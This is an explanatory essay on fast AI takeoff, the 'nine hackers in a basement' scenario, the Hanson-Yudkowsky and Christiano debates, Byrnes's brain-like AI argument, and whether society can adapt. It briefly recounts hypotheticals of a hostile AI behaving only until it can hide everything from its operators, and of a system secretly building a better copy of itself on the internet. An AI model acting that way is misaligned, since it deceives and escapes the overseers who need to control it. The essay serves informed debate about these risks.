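# Fast AI takeoff, the "nine hackers in a basement" scenario, and whether society could adapt in time

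## What a fast takeoff is, and what it would mean for society to absorb AI

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of intellectual work. A fast takeoff, also called a hard takeoff or "foom", lasts days, weeks or months. Nobody has observed a takeoff, and researchers disagree about how long one would last.

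In the best-known picture of a fast takeoff, a small group of programmers, working out of sight on modest hardware, finds something everyone else has missed. Their program becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, each improvement makes the next one easier to find, and within weeks it is more capable than any person or institution. Outsiders learn of the project only afterwards. This scenario is sometimes called "nine hackers in a basement", using "hackers" in the old sense of gifted programmers. Some people conclude that society would have no time to learn to use the technology, govern it or benefit from it.

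The story contains three separate claims: that AI capability jumps, that a small, unnoticed team causes the jump, and that people and institutions cannot adapt in time. Any one of them could be true even if the other two are false.

A sudden jump in capability doesn't have to come from a few hackers in a basement. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, recounts a long dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects a sudden takeoff, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who thinks a gradual one is more likely. Yudkowsky's examples of jumps include the atomic bomb and AlphaGo, the program that far outplayed all earlier Go software. A Google subsidiary built AlphaGo, and the Manhattan Project, though secret, was one of the largest industrial efforts of its time. Bitcoin, also on Yudkowsky's list, is closer to the basement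 scenario, because one programmer or a small group created it under a pseudonym. Even so, governments have had well over a decade to decide how to respond to it.

A small team could also reach superintelligence first without a sudden jump in capabilities, by staying slightly ahead of a steady trend for years while nobody noticed. Society could run out of time to adapt even if no small team were involved and progress were smooth and fully public. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), AI that speeds up research could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, with consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions arriving in rapid succession.

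### How long is fast?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, measure the speed of takeoff by the time between the first near-human-level AI and one that far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas. They also allow a different endpoint, when AI does almost all economically productive work. They call a takeoff fast if it takes months, weeks or days, and slow if it takes years or decades.

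The philosopher Nick Bostrom used different cutoffs in *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book that popularized the subject. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, gives his three speeds: fast is minutes to days, moderate is months to years, and slow is decades or centuries. People who agree on the dates can therefore still disagree about what to call the takeoff. Bostrom would call takeoffs of three months and five years both moderate, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord would call the first fast and the second slow. Christiano instead measures speed by the growth of the world economy, and even a takeoff that is "slow" in his sense would bring faster growth than any in economic history.

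### Effort divided by difficulty

Bostrom's model of the process is one line long:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimization power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain takes. The equation is true by definition, so forecasting with it requires assumptions about how the two quantities behave.

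If people supply all the effort at a constant rate and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows linearly. If the AI instead supplies effort in proportion to its own intelligence, growth becomes exponential, with a fixed doubling time. This is the simplest form of recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next). It need not be fast, since with a doubling time of one year, a thousandfold gain takes ten years. Growth is much faster if difficulty also falls. If difficulty halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings would fit within two years, though in practice some physical limit would end the growth earlier. But if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, it exactly cancels the AI's extra effort, and growth is linear again. How long a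 takeoff lasts therefore depends not only on the feedback loop but also on how difficulty changes along the way, which the equation doesn't specify.

Bostrom expected effort to rise and difficulty to hold steady or fall. Effort would rise first because human-level AI would attract interest and money, and later because the system would reach "crossover", the point beyond which its own work drives most of its further improvement. Difficulty might fall because a project could buy far more hardware, because the AI could quickly read everything humanity has written, or because someone found the one missing insight when everything else was ready. Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but did not rule out a slow one.

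The weak point is that a project can be very far from crossover, as a rough calculation about Google in *Superintelligence 6* shows. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05% of its working time, so its next improvement arrives 1.0005 times as fast, which is a negligible feedback loop. To reach crossover, a project has to supply most of its own inputs, and most projects get nearly everything they use from the rest of the world.

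A commenter on the guide also questions whether the difficulty would fall. Reading the internet is an obvious way to reach human level, so an AI at that level would probably have done it already. This has been true of large language models, whose developers trained them on much of the public web while they were still far below human level, so much of that gain came early. The same objection applies to cheap hardware, because a developer that already fills data centers has less room to multiply its computing power suddenly than one that starts on a few machines.

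### Sudden, and in one place

A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend in a single step, but a steep trend can feel the same to people living through it. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, everything in society changes, even though the growth rate is the same.

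In Bostrom's scenario, AI lacks one last insight, and finding it would cause a true discontinuity, a leap from below human level to far above it. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* calls this "grossly implausible", partly because AI research had made "slow but steady" progress for sixty years. Progress is no longer slow, and people still dispute whether it is steady.

Even Robin Hanson, an economist who has long argued against Yudkowsky on this, allowed for a sharp threshold in the case of whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running it as software. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their exchanges from 2008 onward. In one of them, Hanson says that an emulation that is almost right does nothing useful, while one that is right works as well as a person. Whether this jump in capability leads to a fast takeoff depends on the price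 of computing at the time. If computing is cheap, the first team to succeed can run a great many copies at once, but if it is expensive, the team gets a few costly minds and no sudden economic power.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed most about where the growth would happen. A takeoff is local when a single project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world, and global when many projects and industries grow together. *Tracing the steps* quotes Hanson asking in 2011 whether "some small nucleus" would control all the resources or the whole civilization would take part. A local takeoff could still come from a large project, such as a company with thousands of staff and its own power stations.

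In 2008 Hanson listed conditions that determine how far a leader gets ahead. Leads grow when quality depends on a few crucial choices and when early wins help produce later ones. They shrink when information leaks, when rivals share standards, and when firms need each other's products. Hanson's cautionary example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built the computer mouse and working hypertext in the 1960s to make itself better at building tools. The team was small and had a self-improvement loop and a head start of many years, but Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Yudkowsky replied that the loop was too weak because better tools didn't improve the brains using them.

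### Absorption and its clocks

Absorbing a technology means that people, firms and institutions learn to use it, benefit from it and govern it. This involves several processes that move at different speeds, and much of the confusion about whether society could keep up comes from treating them as one.

Diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, is only part of absorbing AI, and its pace varies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compare two cases. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. American manufacturing as a whole saw productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after the first factories adopted it. A person can open a chatbot in a minute, but a firm may have to rearrange its buildings, jobs and suppliers to get the full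 benefit of a new technology. Its workers also have to retrain, and they learn at human speed however quickly the software improves.

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) derives a set of aims that deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. One of them, as *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* summarizes it, is "non-turbulence", because when technology changes quickly, legislators either rush rules through or take so long that the world has changed again before the rules arrive. Safety testing and expert assessment have the same problem. The *International AI Safety Report* was published in January 2025 as an annual report, but Sarma and colleagues note that it needed two updates before the end of the year because AI capabilities had moved faster than its schedule.

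Absorbing AI also involves public decision, in which a society works out what it wants from the technology and who gets to choose. Sandberg (2018) warns that very fast computing could make systems run too fast for their oversight to keep up, and could bring so much change that a society's "change budget" runs out. Such a budget is hard to measure, but it accounts for the combined effect of many changes, which the other parts leave out. A country might cope with any one of ten upheavals but not with all ten in the same year.

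Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be right. In a laboratory, the pace depends on computing power, experiments and research effort, including research done by AI. Outside, it depends on regulators, budgets, contracts and habits. A developer may also keep a system in-house for legal or strategic reasons, in which case adoption outside has hardly begun. Because the two paces differ, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's two endpoints, superhuman ability and an economy that runs on AI, could be years apart.

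The gap could narrow, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, and Sarma and colleagues suggest that a capable enough AI might help deploy itself. Some effects also don't depend on deployment. A system that can break into computer networks matters to security as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it. Sarma and colleagues therefore advise basing safety measures on what AI can do, and labor and education policy on effects that show up in the economy. Slow diffusion holds back the benefits of AI much more reliably than it holds back the harms.

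### Where the basement came from

The image goes back at least to a June 2011 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* records Yudkowsky using the phrase "brain in a box in a basement," which he said he loved and had stolen from someone else. The team he described combined a few deep insights of its own with everything other researchers had published, then went down to the basement and built an AI that could reprogram itself. Hanson compared the idea to a Bond villain, or Captain Nemo alone on an island outdoing the whole world.

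In describing the basement, Yudkowsky was also partly describing his own employer, the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He told the audience that the institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish theirs. He drew laughter by replying "We were not planning to have any windows in the basement" when a listener asked whether the team there would release nothing until it had the thing that would take over the world.

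Two years later the plan was slightly less strict. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky conceded that a safe AI did not have to come from "MIRI's basement", so long as the project that built it took safety seriously enough from the start. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, took part in the same conversation and, in an example involving an advanced vision system, assumed that Google would build it.

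The number of people in the basement varies between accounts. Later arguments about takeoff speed mention "ten people in a basement", while a comment under *Superintelligence 6* has "9 men in a basement". According to that comment, the size of the team matters to the theory because a human-level AI might earn or steal money. This could suddenly multiply the resources of nine people in a basement, whereas a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would already have had the money.

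## The case that a small team could produce superintelligence suddenly

Yudkowsky's argument for the basement scenario starts from the observation that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain as humans, yet do no science and play no part in the economy. He concludes that a small change in a mind's design can produce an enormous change in what it can do, and that a single AI project might find such a change before anyone else. He has defended versions of this argument since his 2008 exchange with Hanson. In 2025 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, revived the scenario with a different mechanism and numerical estimates.

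### From chimpanzees to a first prototype

In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky first argued that a brain can't be all that complicated. He put the human genome at 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, so whatever makes people intelligent has to fit into less than that. One commenter on the transcript thought size was a poor guide to difficulty, because a megabyte of deep ideas could be harder to understand than a vast file of routine parts. Yudkowsky would probably agree, since he found it shocking that something so simple could be so hard to figure out.

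Yudkowsky next compared humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains have almost exactly the same areas as human brains, though some are smaller. The two lineages split about five million years ago, which he considered too recent for evolution to have built complicated new machinery. He concluded that the difference must be a fairly small addition, but that it affects abilities so broadly that humans outperform chimpanzees in every branch of science.

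Humans owe their success to culture as well as to having the right kind of brain. Yudkowsky brought up Kanzi, an ape who picked up some human skills as an infant while researchers were trying to teach his mother, but who did not go on to do science. Culture was also necessary, since people lived for well over a hundred thousand years with essentially modern brains before anyone farmed. The biological threshold, if there was one, therefore took a very long time to change the world. An AI might skip most of that delay, because it would start with human culture already written down.

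In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky used the same history to make a claim about returns on effort. If each gain in intelligence had been much harder to find than the one before, evolution should have taken far longer to find the later gains. But the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from australopithecines to *Homo erectus*. By this argument, difficulty, in the sense of Bostrom's equation, did not rise steeply over that range. The inference only works if selection for intelligence stayed about equally strong throughout. It also relies on one lineage, and Yudkowsky had admitted in 2011 that he was reasoning from a single sample.

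He also guessed in 2011 that AI needed about ten more major insights, each the size of Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about cause and effect. Judging by an encyclopedia of cognitive science, he said the number was definitely more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. (According to the transcript, he had said 1,000 a moment earlier, which is hard to reconcile with this.) He described the estimate as mostly intuition.

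If ten good ideas are all that's missing, a small team could plausibly find them, and a large staff or a large computer wouldn't help much. Yudkowsky said he wasn't very afraid of governments because he thought the problem needed a few very bright researchers who didn't have to justify a grant every two years. He imagined the first working prototype running on a two-gigahertz processor, which was ordinary laptop hardware at the time.

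That prototype was the turning point in his account, because once one project has a mind that works at all, it can run small experiments on its own processes and keep whatever works better, while everyone else still thinks with a brain they can't modify. It could also run fast. At a million times human speed, a year of thought takes 31 seconds, and 2,400 years, roughly the time since Socrates, takes 21 hours. This assumes that a computer does as much thinking per step as a brain, in which billions of neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky didn't expect the first version to be faster at everything, and thought it might do arithmetic far faster than people and basic science a bit slower. But its builders could enlarge it, and he believed that enlarging one mind achieves much more than adding minds, because by his figures a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four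 chimpanzees can't compete with one human.

Yudkowsky compared the moment of takeoff to a nuclear pile going critical, in 2008 and again in 2011. If a pile starts with a million neutrons and each leads on average to 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, about 45 are left after ten thousand generations. If each leads to 1.001 instead, there are about 22 billion. AI research would behave like the second pile if each improvement led, on average, to slightly more than one further improvement of the same size. Hanson doubted that any single project would reach that point, because he expected many developers to find many small pieces of intelligence.

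### Whether evolution is a fair comparison

Christiano answered the chimpanzee argument in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. Chimpanzees are nearly useless, he wrote, because evolution never selected them for usefulness. It selected for survival and reproduction, which may have improved quite steadily from ape to human, while the ability to do physics, which nothing selected for, shot up as a side effect. He thought that in technology, too, the features engineers work on improve gradually, while those they ignore can change abruptly. AI developers work directly on usefulness, so they should produce a long series of increasingly useful systems. If general intelligence helps, a weak form of it should appear early.

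In 2021 Yudkowsky replied that this argument dismisses the evidence without replacing it. He agreed that AI development differs from evolution, but not that this makes smooth progress the default. A few extra genes turned an animal adapted to chimpanzee problems into one that could eventually build nuclear power stations. He concluded that in at least one place among possible mind designs, a small change brings a very large and broad gain, whatever process searches those designs. Chimpanzees don't get 10% of the way to the Moon, and Yudkowsky thinks this reflects how minds work, so selecting apes for spaceflight wouldn't have made their progress gradual.

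This reply is not enough for Yudkowsky to base a forecast on. It shows that there is a sudden jump in ability somewhere, but AI developers could build many useful things before they reach it. Yudkowsky partly conceded this. He said that gradient descent, which trains a neural network through many tiny corrections, might follow a more gradual path than evolution did, and that things other than humanlike minds might come first and stay around for a few years. If GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, counted as one of those things, he said, then those years had already begun. Language models have since spent years being partly useful, as one would expect from Christiano's account. Yudkowsky's argument now depends on whether a sudden jump still lies ahead, perhaps on a path that language models don't take.

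### Most of the technology, little of the impact

The dispute over chimpanzees was part of a more general one. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already transforms the world. Yudkowsky agreed that a slightly worse AI would come first, but not that it would transform the world. He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical and produced very little power. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none that flew at a fifth of its speed. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions.

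Yudkowsky had several explanations for this pattern. Sometimes the last piece added to a system produces most of the improvement. AlphaGo added only a little to the techniques it borrowed, yet it broke the trend in Go. In other cases the threshold is in the outside world. A hostile AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators still has reason to behave, because it will expect them to catch it. A slight gain in ability that lets it hide everything removes that reason and completely changes its conduct. Regulation can also create a threshold. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves almost nothing if approval takes a year, so better AI may change little until it can get around the approval process. Finally, a system that can redesign itself may cross the same kind of threshold as the nuclear pile.

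Yudkowsky's counterexamples show that a smooth rise in technology doesn't guarantee a smooth rise in impact, but this doesn't mean AI will jump. Some of the examples are also weaker than they look. Bitcoin had almost no impact in its first year, even though all its ideas were in place. On AlphaGo, Christiano thought that large jumps are easier in fields where few people have spent much money. He expected AI companies to have invested trillions of dollars before AI became transformative, by which time one clever team would find it much harder to leap ahead.

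By 2021, Yudkowsky's own illustrations were no longer set in a basement. In a scenario he sketched that year, a system is helping with a dozen experiments inside DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Its developers get excited and give it ten times the computing power, and the result secretly builds a better version of itself elsewhere on the internet. The jump is as sudden as it was in 2011, but it happens at one of the best-funded laboratories in the world.

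### Byrnes and the simple core of intelligence

*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) defends the idea that a small team could suddenly produce superintelligence. Most researchers had abandoned this idea, and Christiano had called it "improbable and crazy". Byrnes estimates that over 95% of the people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. He instead expects a different kind of AI to arrive later, with little warning, and to need very little computing power.

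Byrnes's central claim is that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and that language models don't have it. He thinks they get nearly all their power from imitating human text. This makes them capable quickly but gives them no obvious way to get far beyond what people already know, so developers have to make up the difference with more computing power and engineering. As a test for this core, Byrnes suggests having an AI found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. People build such companies, and the AI of 2025 could do parts of the work if people kept assigning the tasks and coordinating the project. Byrnes doesn't think language models will ever manage the whole job, whatever extra training and tools developers give them.

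As evidence that such a core exists, Byrnes points to the human cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He describes it as more or less one learning algorithm, repeated across 100 million similar units of about six layers each, which starts out random and learns from experience. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it had little time to change after the split from chimpanzees. (The argument up to this point is Yudkowsky's, from 2011.) With no further modification to that design, people invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes is especially struck by how little preparation a brain needs. Someone can pick up the controls of an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot and improve a great deal within hours, without a research program first. An AI with the same core could take up industrial design or robotics in the same way, without anyone developing a special version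 for each job.

Neuroscientists don't know how the cortex learns. Their dozens of theories contradict one another, and none has produced a simulation that does anything impressive. Byrnes takes this as a sign that something important is still undiscovered. One commenter on the essay disagrees, citing the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already uncovered many of the cortex's secrets. On that view, the simple core may already be inside today's models, and people overlook it because they can see how it works and it isn't as magical as they hoped. The cortex is proof that some algorithm can learn the way people do, but we can't tell from it whether that algorithm is very different from a language model's, or whether a few people could find it.

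Byrnes thinks such a powerful algorithm could exist even though no one has found it yet. He concedes that valuable inventions seldom go unnoticed for years, but he gives a few examples: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, and a redesigned baseball bat that caught on in 2025. Another is Pearl's work on causation, which Yudkowsky had used as his unit of insight, and which cleared up decades of confusion with a fairly simple framework. Byrnes also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. As of 2025, a million-dollar prize for a proof had gone unclaimed for many years. He wrote that billions of dollars of research might or might not have produced a proof, and that the proof might turn out to be elegant once someone found it.

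### Thirty person-years and a gaming computer

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could run a human-level AI of this kind and also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the computation that language models needed in 2022. GPT-4 took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, so that comes to $2 \times 10^{22}$ at most. Training on one gaming card would be slow, so he expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips and finish in a couple of weeks. This is roughly consistent with his estimate of the computation, because ten such chips can do about $10^{16}$ operations per second, which gives 23 days at full speed. One commenter puts the price of $3 \times 10^{23}$ operations at about $200,000 in 2025, so Byrnes's run would cost around $13,000, which nine hackers could afford. The estimate depends heavily on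 Byrnes's opinions about what the brain is computing, and he defends it in a separate essay.

Byrnes thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive that language models can't, superintelligence is only 0 to 30 person-years of research away. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario built around language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Nine people working for two years would supply 18 person-years, which is within Byrnes's range. But his estimate leaves out the obscure work before the first impressive result, which could go on for decades. He guesses that the new AI will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years".

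Byrnes expects the same stretch to take between zero and two years of calendar time. Two years would be too slow for a fast takeoff on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's scale, but they measure from near human level, while Byrnes measures from when the AI still seems irrelevant. At the short end of his range, a single training run could take the system past both thresholds in the same week.

Byrnes expects so little work because this AI would not learn by imitation. A language model reaches human-level writing easily by learning from human writing, but then it has no better writers to imitate. A system that has to work everything out for itself has great difficulty reaching human understanding, but if it can get that far, Byrnes sees no reason for it to stop there. He compares it to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level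 of a skilled human takes a lot of effort, and getting it far beyond that takes very little more. A machine could also go well beyond the human level because it could have more neurons than a brain, run faster, copy itself and merge what the copies have learned.

Partial versions of the new AI would exist for some time, but Byrnes thinks hardly anyone would pay attention to them because language models would be better at everything people care about. The new AI would therefore seem to arrive suddenly partly because few people had noticed the earlier versions. The better language models get, the more capable a rival has to be before anyone takes it seriously, and the closer it will be to superintelligence by then.

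Several commenters thought he was underestimating the remaining work. One used the AlphaZero comparison to estimate that going from skilled to strongly superhuman play would take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If the same multiple applied to a $13,000 training run, the cost would rise to $400,000 to $4 million, which a large company could easily pay but would be a serious obstacle for people in a basement. The same commenter expects the first version of any new method to be crude and inefficient. More than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone with an enormous cluster should be able to train a system that does much of AI research. Companies with data centers would then make the remaining discoveries before the basement team could.

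Another commenter supposed that the brain depends on something like 20 separate innovations. Evolution works by small steps and keeps only what helps, so each innovation must have been useful when it appeared. An AI with only the first few should therefore also be somewhat useful, and finding the rest might take years.

Byrnes replies that people who expect a gradual rise have to name a bottleneck that would let the AI do impressive work but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one, and he says that researchers who got stuck could look for the missing details in some 100,000 neuroscience papers. It's a good challenge, but his critics have offered two candidates, the undiscovered innovations and a first version that needs a thousand times as much computing power as a brain. Byrnes doubts the second. He argued in 2026 that the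 efficiency gains in language models have depended on their reliance on huge amounts of data and computing power, and that brain-like AI wouldn't have that reliance. Nobody understands the cortex well enough to rule out either candidate.

### A fast takeoff without self-improvement

Byrnes thinks that once someone has the right kind of algorithm, a few people putting in ordinary effort can reach superintelligence. Most other accounts of a fast takeoff depend on AI taking over AI research. Bostrom models the speed of a takeoff as effort divided by difficulty. People who expect a fast takeoff from language models assume that difficulty is high and rising, but that effort rises faster still as AI supplies more of it. Byrnes expects a similar speed because he thinks that, with the right kind of algorithm, difficulty stays low all the way to superintelligence.

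Byrnes disagrees here with Yudkowsky, who put great weight on AI becoming better than humans at improving AI. Byrnes agrees that it would, but thinks it would happen too late to make much difference. In his view, a system that good at AI research would already have the core of intelligence, which would make it just as good at everything else. He compares the result to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann. They could certainly do excellent research on improving themselves, but Byrnes questions whether it would matter by that point.

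The source of the speed matters to anyone trying to slow a takeoff. If it comes from self-improvement, a developer can slow the takeoff by keeping its AI away from AI research. Byrnes thinks this precaution would remove only the last part of the acceleration. In his view, a team could forbid its system to touch its own code and still end up with a superintelligence, because ordinary training and a bit more human research are enough. He thinks a single group with a big lead and very good secrecy could deliberately delay the takeoff, but by months at best. He also doubts that there would be any products to warn outsiders. With so little money at stake in each training run, nobody would press for early revenue, and the engineers would gain more from improving the system than from selling it.

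### What the results of autumn 2026 mean for Byrnes

One of Byrnes's forecasts has already been seriously tested. In 2025 he wrote that language models would remain useful research tools, in the same category as Google or programming software, but would not become autonomous researchers: "I just don't think they'll get that good."

On October 16, 2026, an internal Claude research model at Anthropic found the core of a new algorithm for 3-SAT, a famous problem in computer science. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model had no human input and produced 14 million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation.

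A 3-SAT problem has $n$ variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that each involve three of them. The task is to find out whether any assignment satisfies all the conditions. Checking every assignment takes about $2^n$ steps. The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that for some fixed number $c$ above zero, every algorithm needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps. The new algorithm disproves this because it takes $2^{o(n)}$ steps, so its exponent eventually falls below any fixed fraction of $n$.

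OpenAI proved the same thing independently. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in OpenAI's running time as

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

This improvement grows extremely slowly with the number of variables. Ignoring constants, the exponent per variable only roughly halves between a million variables and $10^{100}$, so the result won't help anyone solve practical problems faster any time soon. But it overturned an assumption that theorists had built on for 27 years, and no human helped find the central idea.

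A month later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann had posed the problem in 1859 (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The next day, independent mathematicians used several different checking programs to confirm that the steps were valid.

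MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. An earlier result involved much less guidance. In August, Anthropic described how a staff member who isn't a mathematician had asked an unreleased Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, and then contributed mostly encouragement. Claude's first 650 ideas all failed. On a second attempt, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. This produced a new partial result, a stronger lower bound than mathematicians had before.

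So the forecast was wrong, at least in mathematics. Search engines and programming software don't find the central idea of a proof. Byrnes can still say that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a proof and give the model a clear signal of success, but nobody can check a business plan that way. He expected language models to fall short of superintelligence even with training on checkable problems, and neither result comes close to running a billion-dollar company alone. His explanation for the limit is harder to defend. If imitation keeps language models near existing human knowledge, they shouldn't be refuting experts' working assumptions. Either newer training methods have taken them past imitation, or imitation was never as limiting as he thought.

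Byrnes considered whether language models might discover the new kind of AI themselves. He thought it unlikely and added that he wasn't sure he cared, since his concern is what happens after the discovery. But it matters a lot for the basement scenario, because if a strong language model can find a missing algorithm by searching for it, the teams with the strongest models and the most chips are the most likely to find it. Outsiders couldn't use the model that solved 3-SAT, for example.

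The Riemann hypothesis has also become an awkward example for Byrnes. It resisted mathematicians for 167 years despite a large prize, but it was solved soon after AI companies applied their best models to it, which suggests that concentrated investment matters more than he allowed. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". So the result hasn't shown so far that hard problems have simple answers, though someone may yet find a short proof.

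The 3-SAT result supports Byrnes's argument much better. Within days, Computational Complexity reports, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted follow-up proofs that aimed for simplicity over speed. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an 18-page version that they call "elementary and self-contained". Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes their statement that they used ChatGPT extensively but that the main ideas behind the constructions are their own. Knowing that a proof exists makes it far easier to find another, but researchers in the field had still failed since 1999 to find an idea that fits into 18 elementary pages.

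Theorists had been relying on the same inference that Byrnes disputes. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a note from two years earlier on why people believed that several similar problems were hard. The first reason each time is that many people had worked on the problem without success, though the note concedes that this is not mathematical evidence. Many researchers had also used the exponential time hypothesis to show that other problems were hard, and people have less reason to attack an assumption they are building on. "Someone would have found it by now" was a bad argument about 3-SAT, but it may be somewhat better about AI, where the rewards for finding a better algorithm are enormous and many people are looking.

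However, after 27 years in which nobody found the simple idea, two companies found it independently, apparently in the same month, once their models were strong enough. If the core of intelligence is an idea of that kind, whoever finds it first may not have it to themselves for long, though on Byrnes's shortest estimate they would need only about a week.

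## The case that progress will be gradual and widely shared

Within days of the 3-SAT result, other researchers posted simpler proofs. Hanson expects AI to develop in much the same way. He thinks good ideas will get out, other people will improve on them, and the whole economy will speed up without any one team getting far ahead. Christiano expects gradual progress for a different reason. He thinks weaker versions of AI will change the world before a very powerful one arrives.

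Both of them still expect enormous change. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes Hanson's forecast that, some time in the next few centuries, the world economy will probably go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it may double every few months. It now doubles about every fifteen years. If it doubled every three months, output would grow sixteenfold in a year.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

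In November 2008, Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists being pitched by a company called UberTool. People use tools to make tools. If tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A, all three can improve together, and they do so fastest when the loop is short and each tool helps the next a lot. UberTool has chosen a promising set of such tools and plans to spend millions improving them this way. It will sell a few minor patents but keep the main improvements for its own toolmakers, until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries.

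UberTool, Hanson's hypothetical company, is the basement scenario without the AI. Hanson asked what could persuade an investor that it had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Improvement loops like UberTool's are common, but they usually run out quickly. In his published exchanges with Yudkowsky, Hanson counted no more than three in all of history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need something on the scale of human brains or industry (he thought farming set too low a standard). He would also be suspicious if the company talked about discounted cash flows, because people who believed in the plan wouldn't talk that way.

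The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of was Engelbart's team. Engelbart described his plan in a 1962 paper, *Augmenting Human Intellect*, when computers were still new, and he foresaw in some detail what the tools would look like. In 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. He never suggested that his team might take over the world, but Hanson thought that if UberTool was a reasonable bet, so was Engelbart. But the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools.

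Hanson doubts that Engelbart was short of ideas. He thinks even seeing a demonstration of modern software would have made little difference to Engelbart. Most tools need thousands of small insights before they work well, and those insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools. A team that keeps its tools to itself loses that help.

Hanson's example is a good one, but it involves only one team, which lost its funding, so nobody knows what another twenty years would have produced. And, as Yudkowsky objected, better tools didn't improve the brains using them. An AI that does research could supply many of the small insights itself, and Hanson's example doesn't show how much that would help.

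### How big are the missing ideas?

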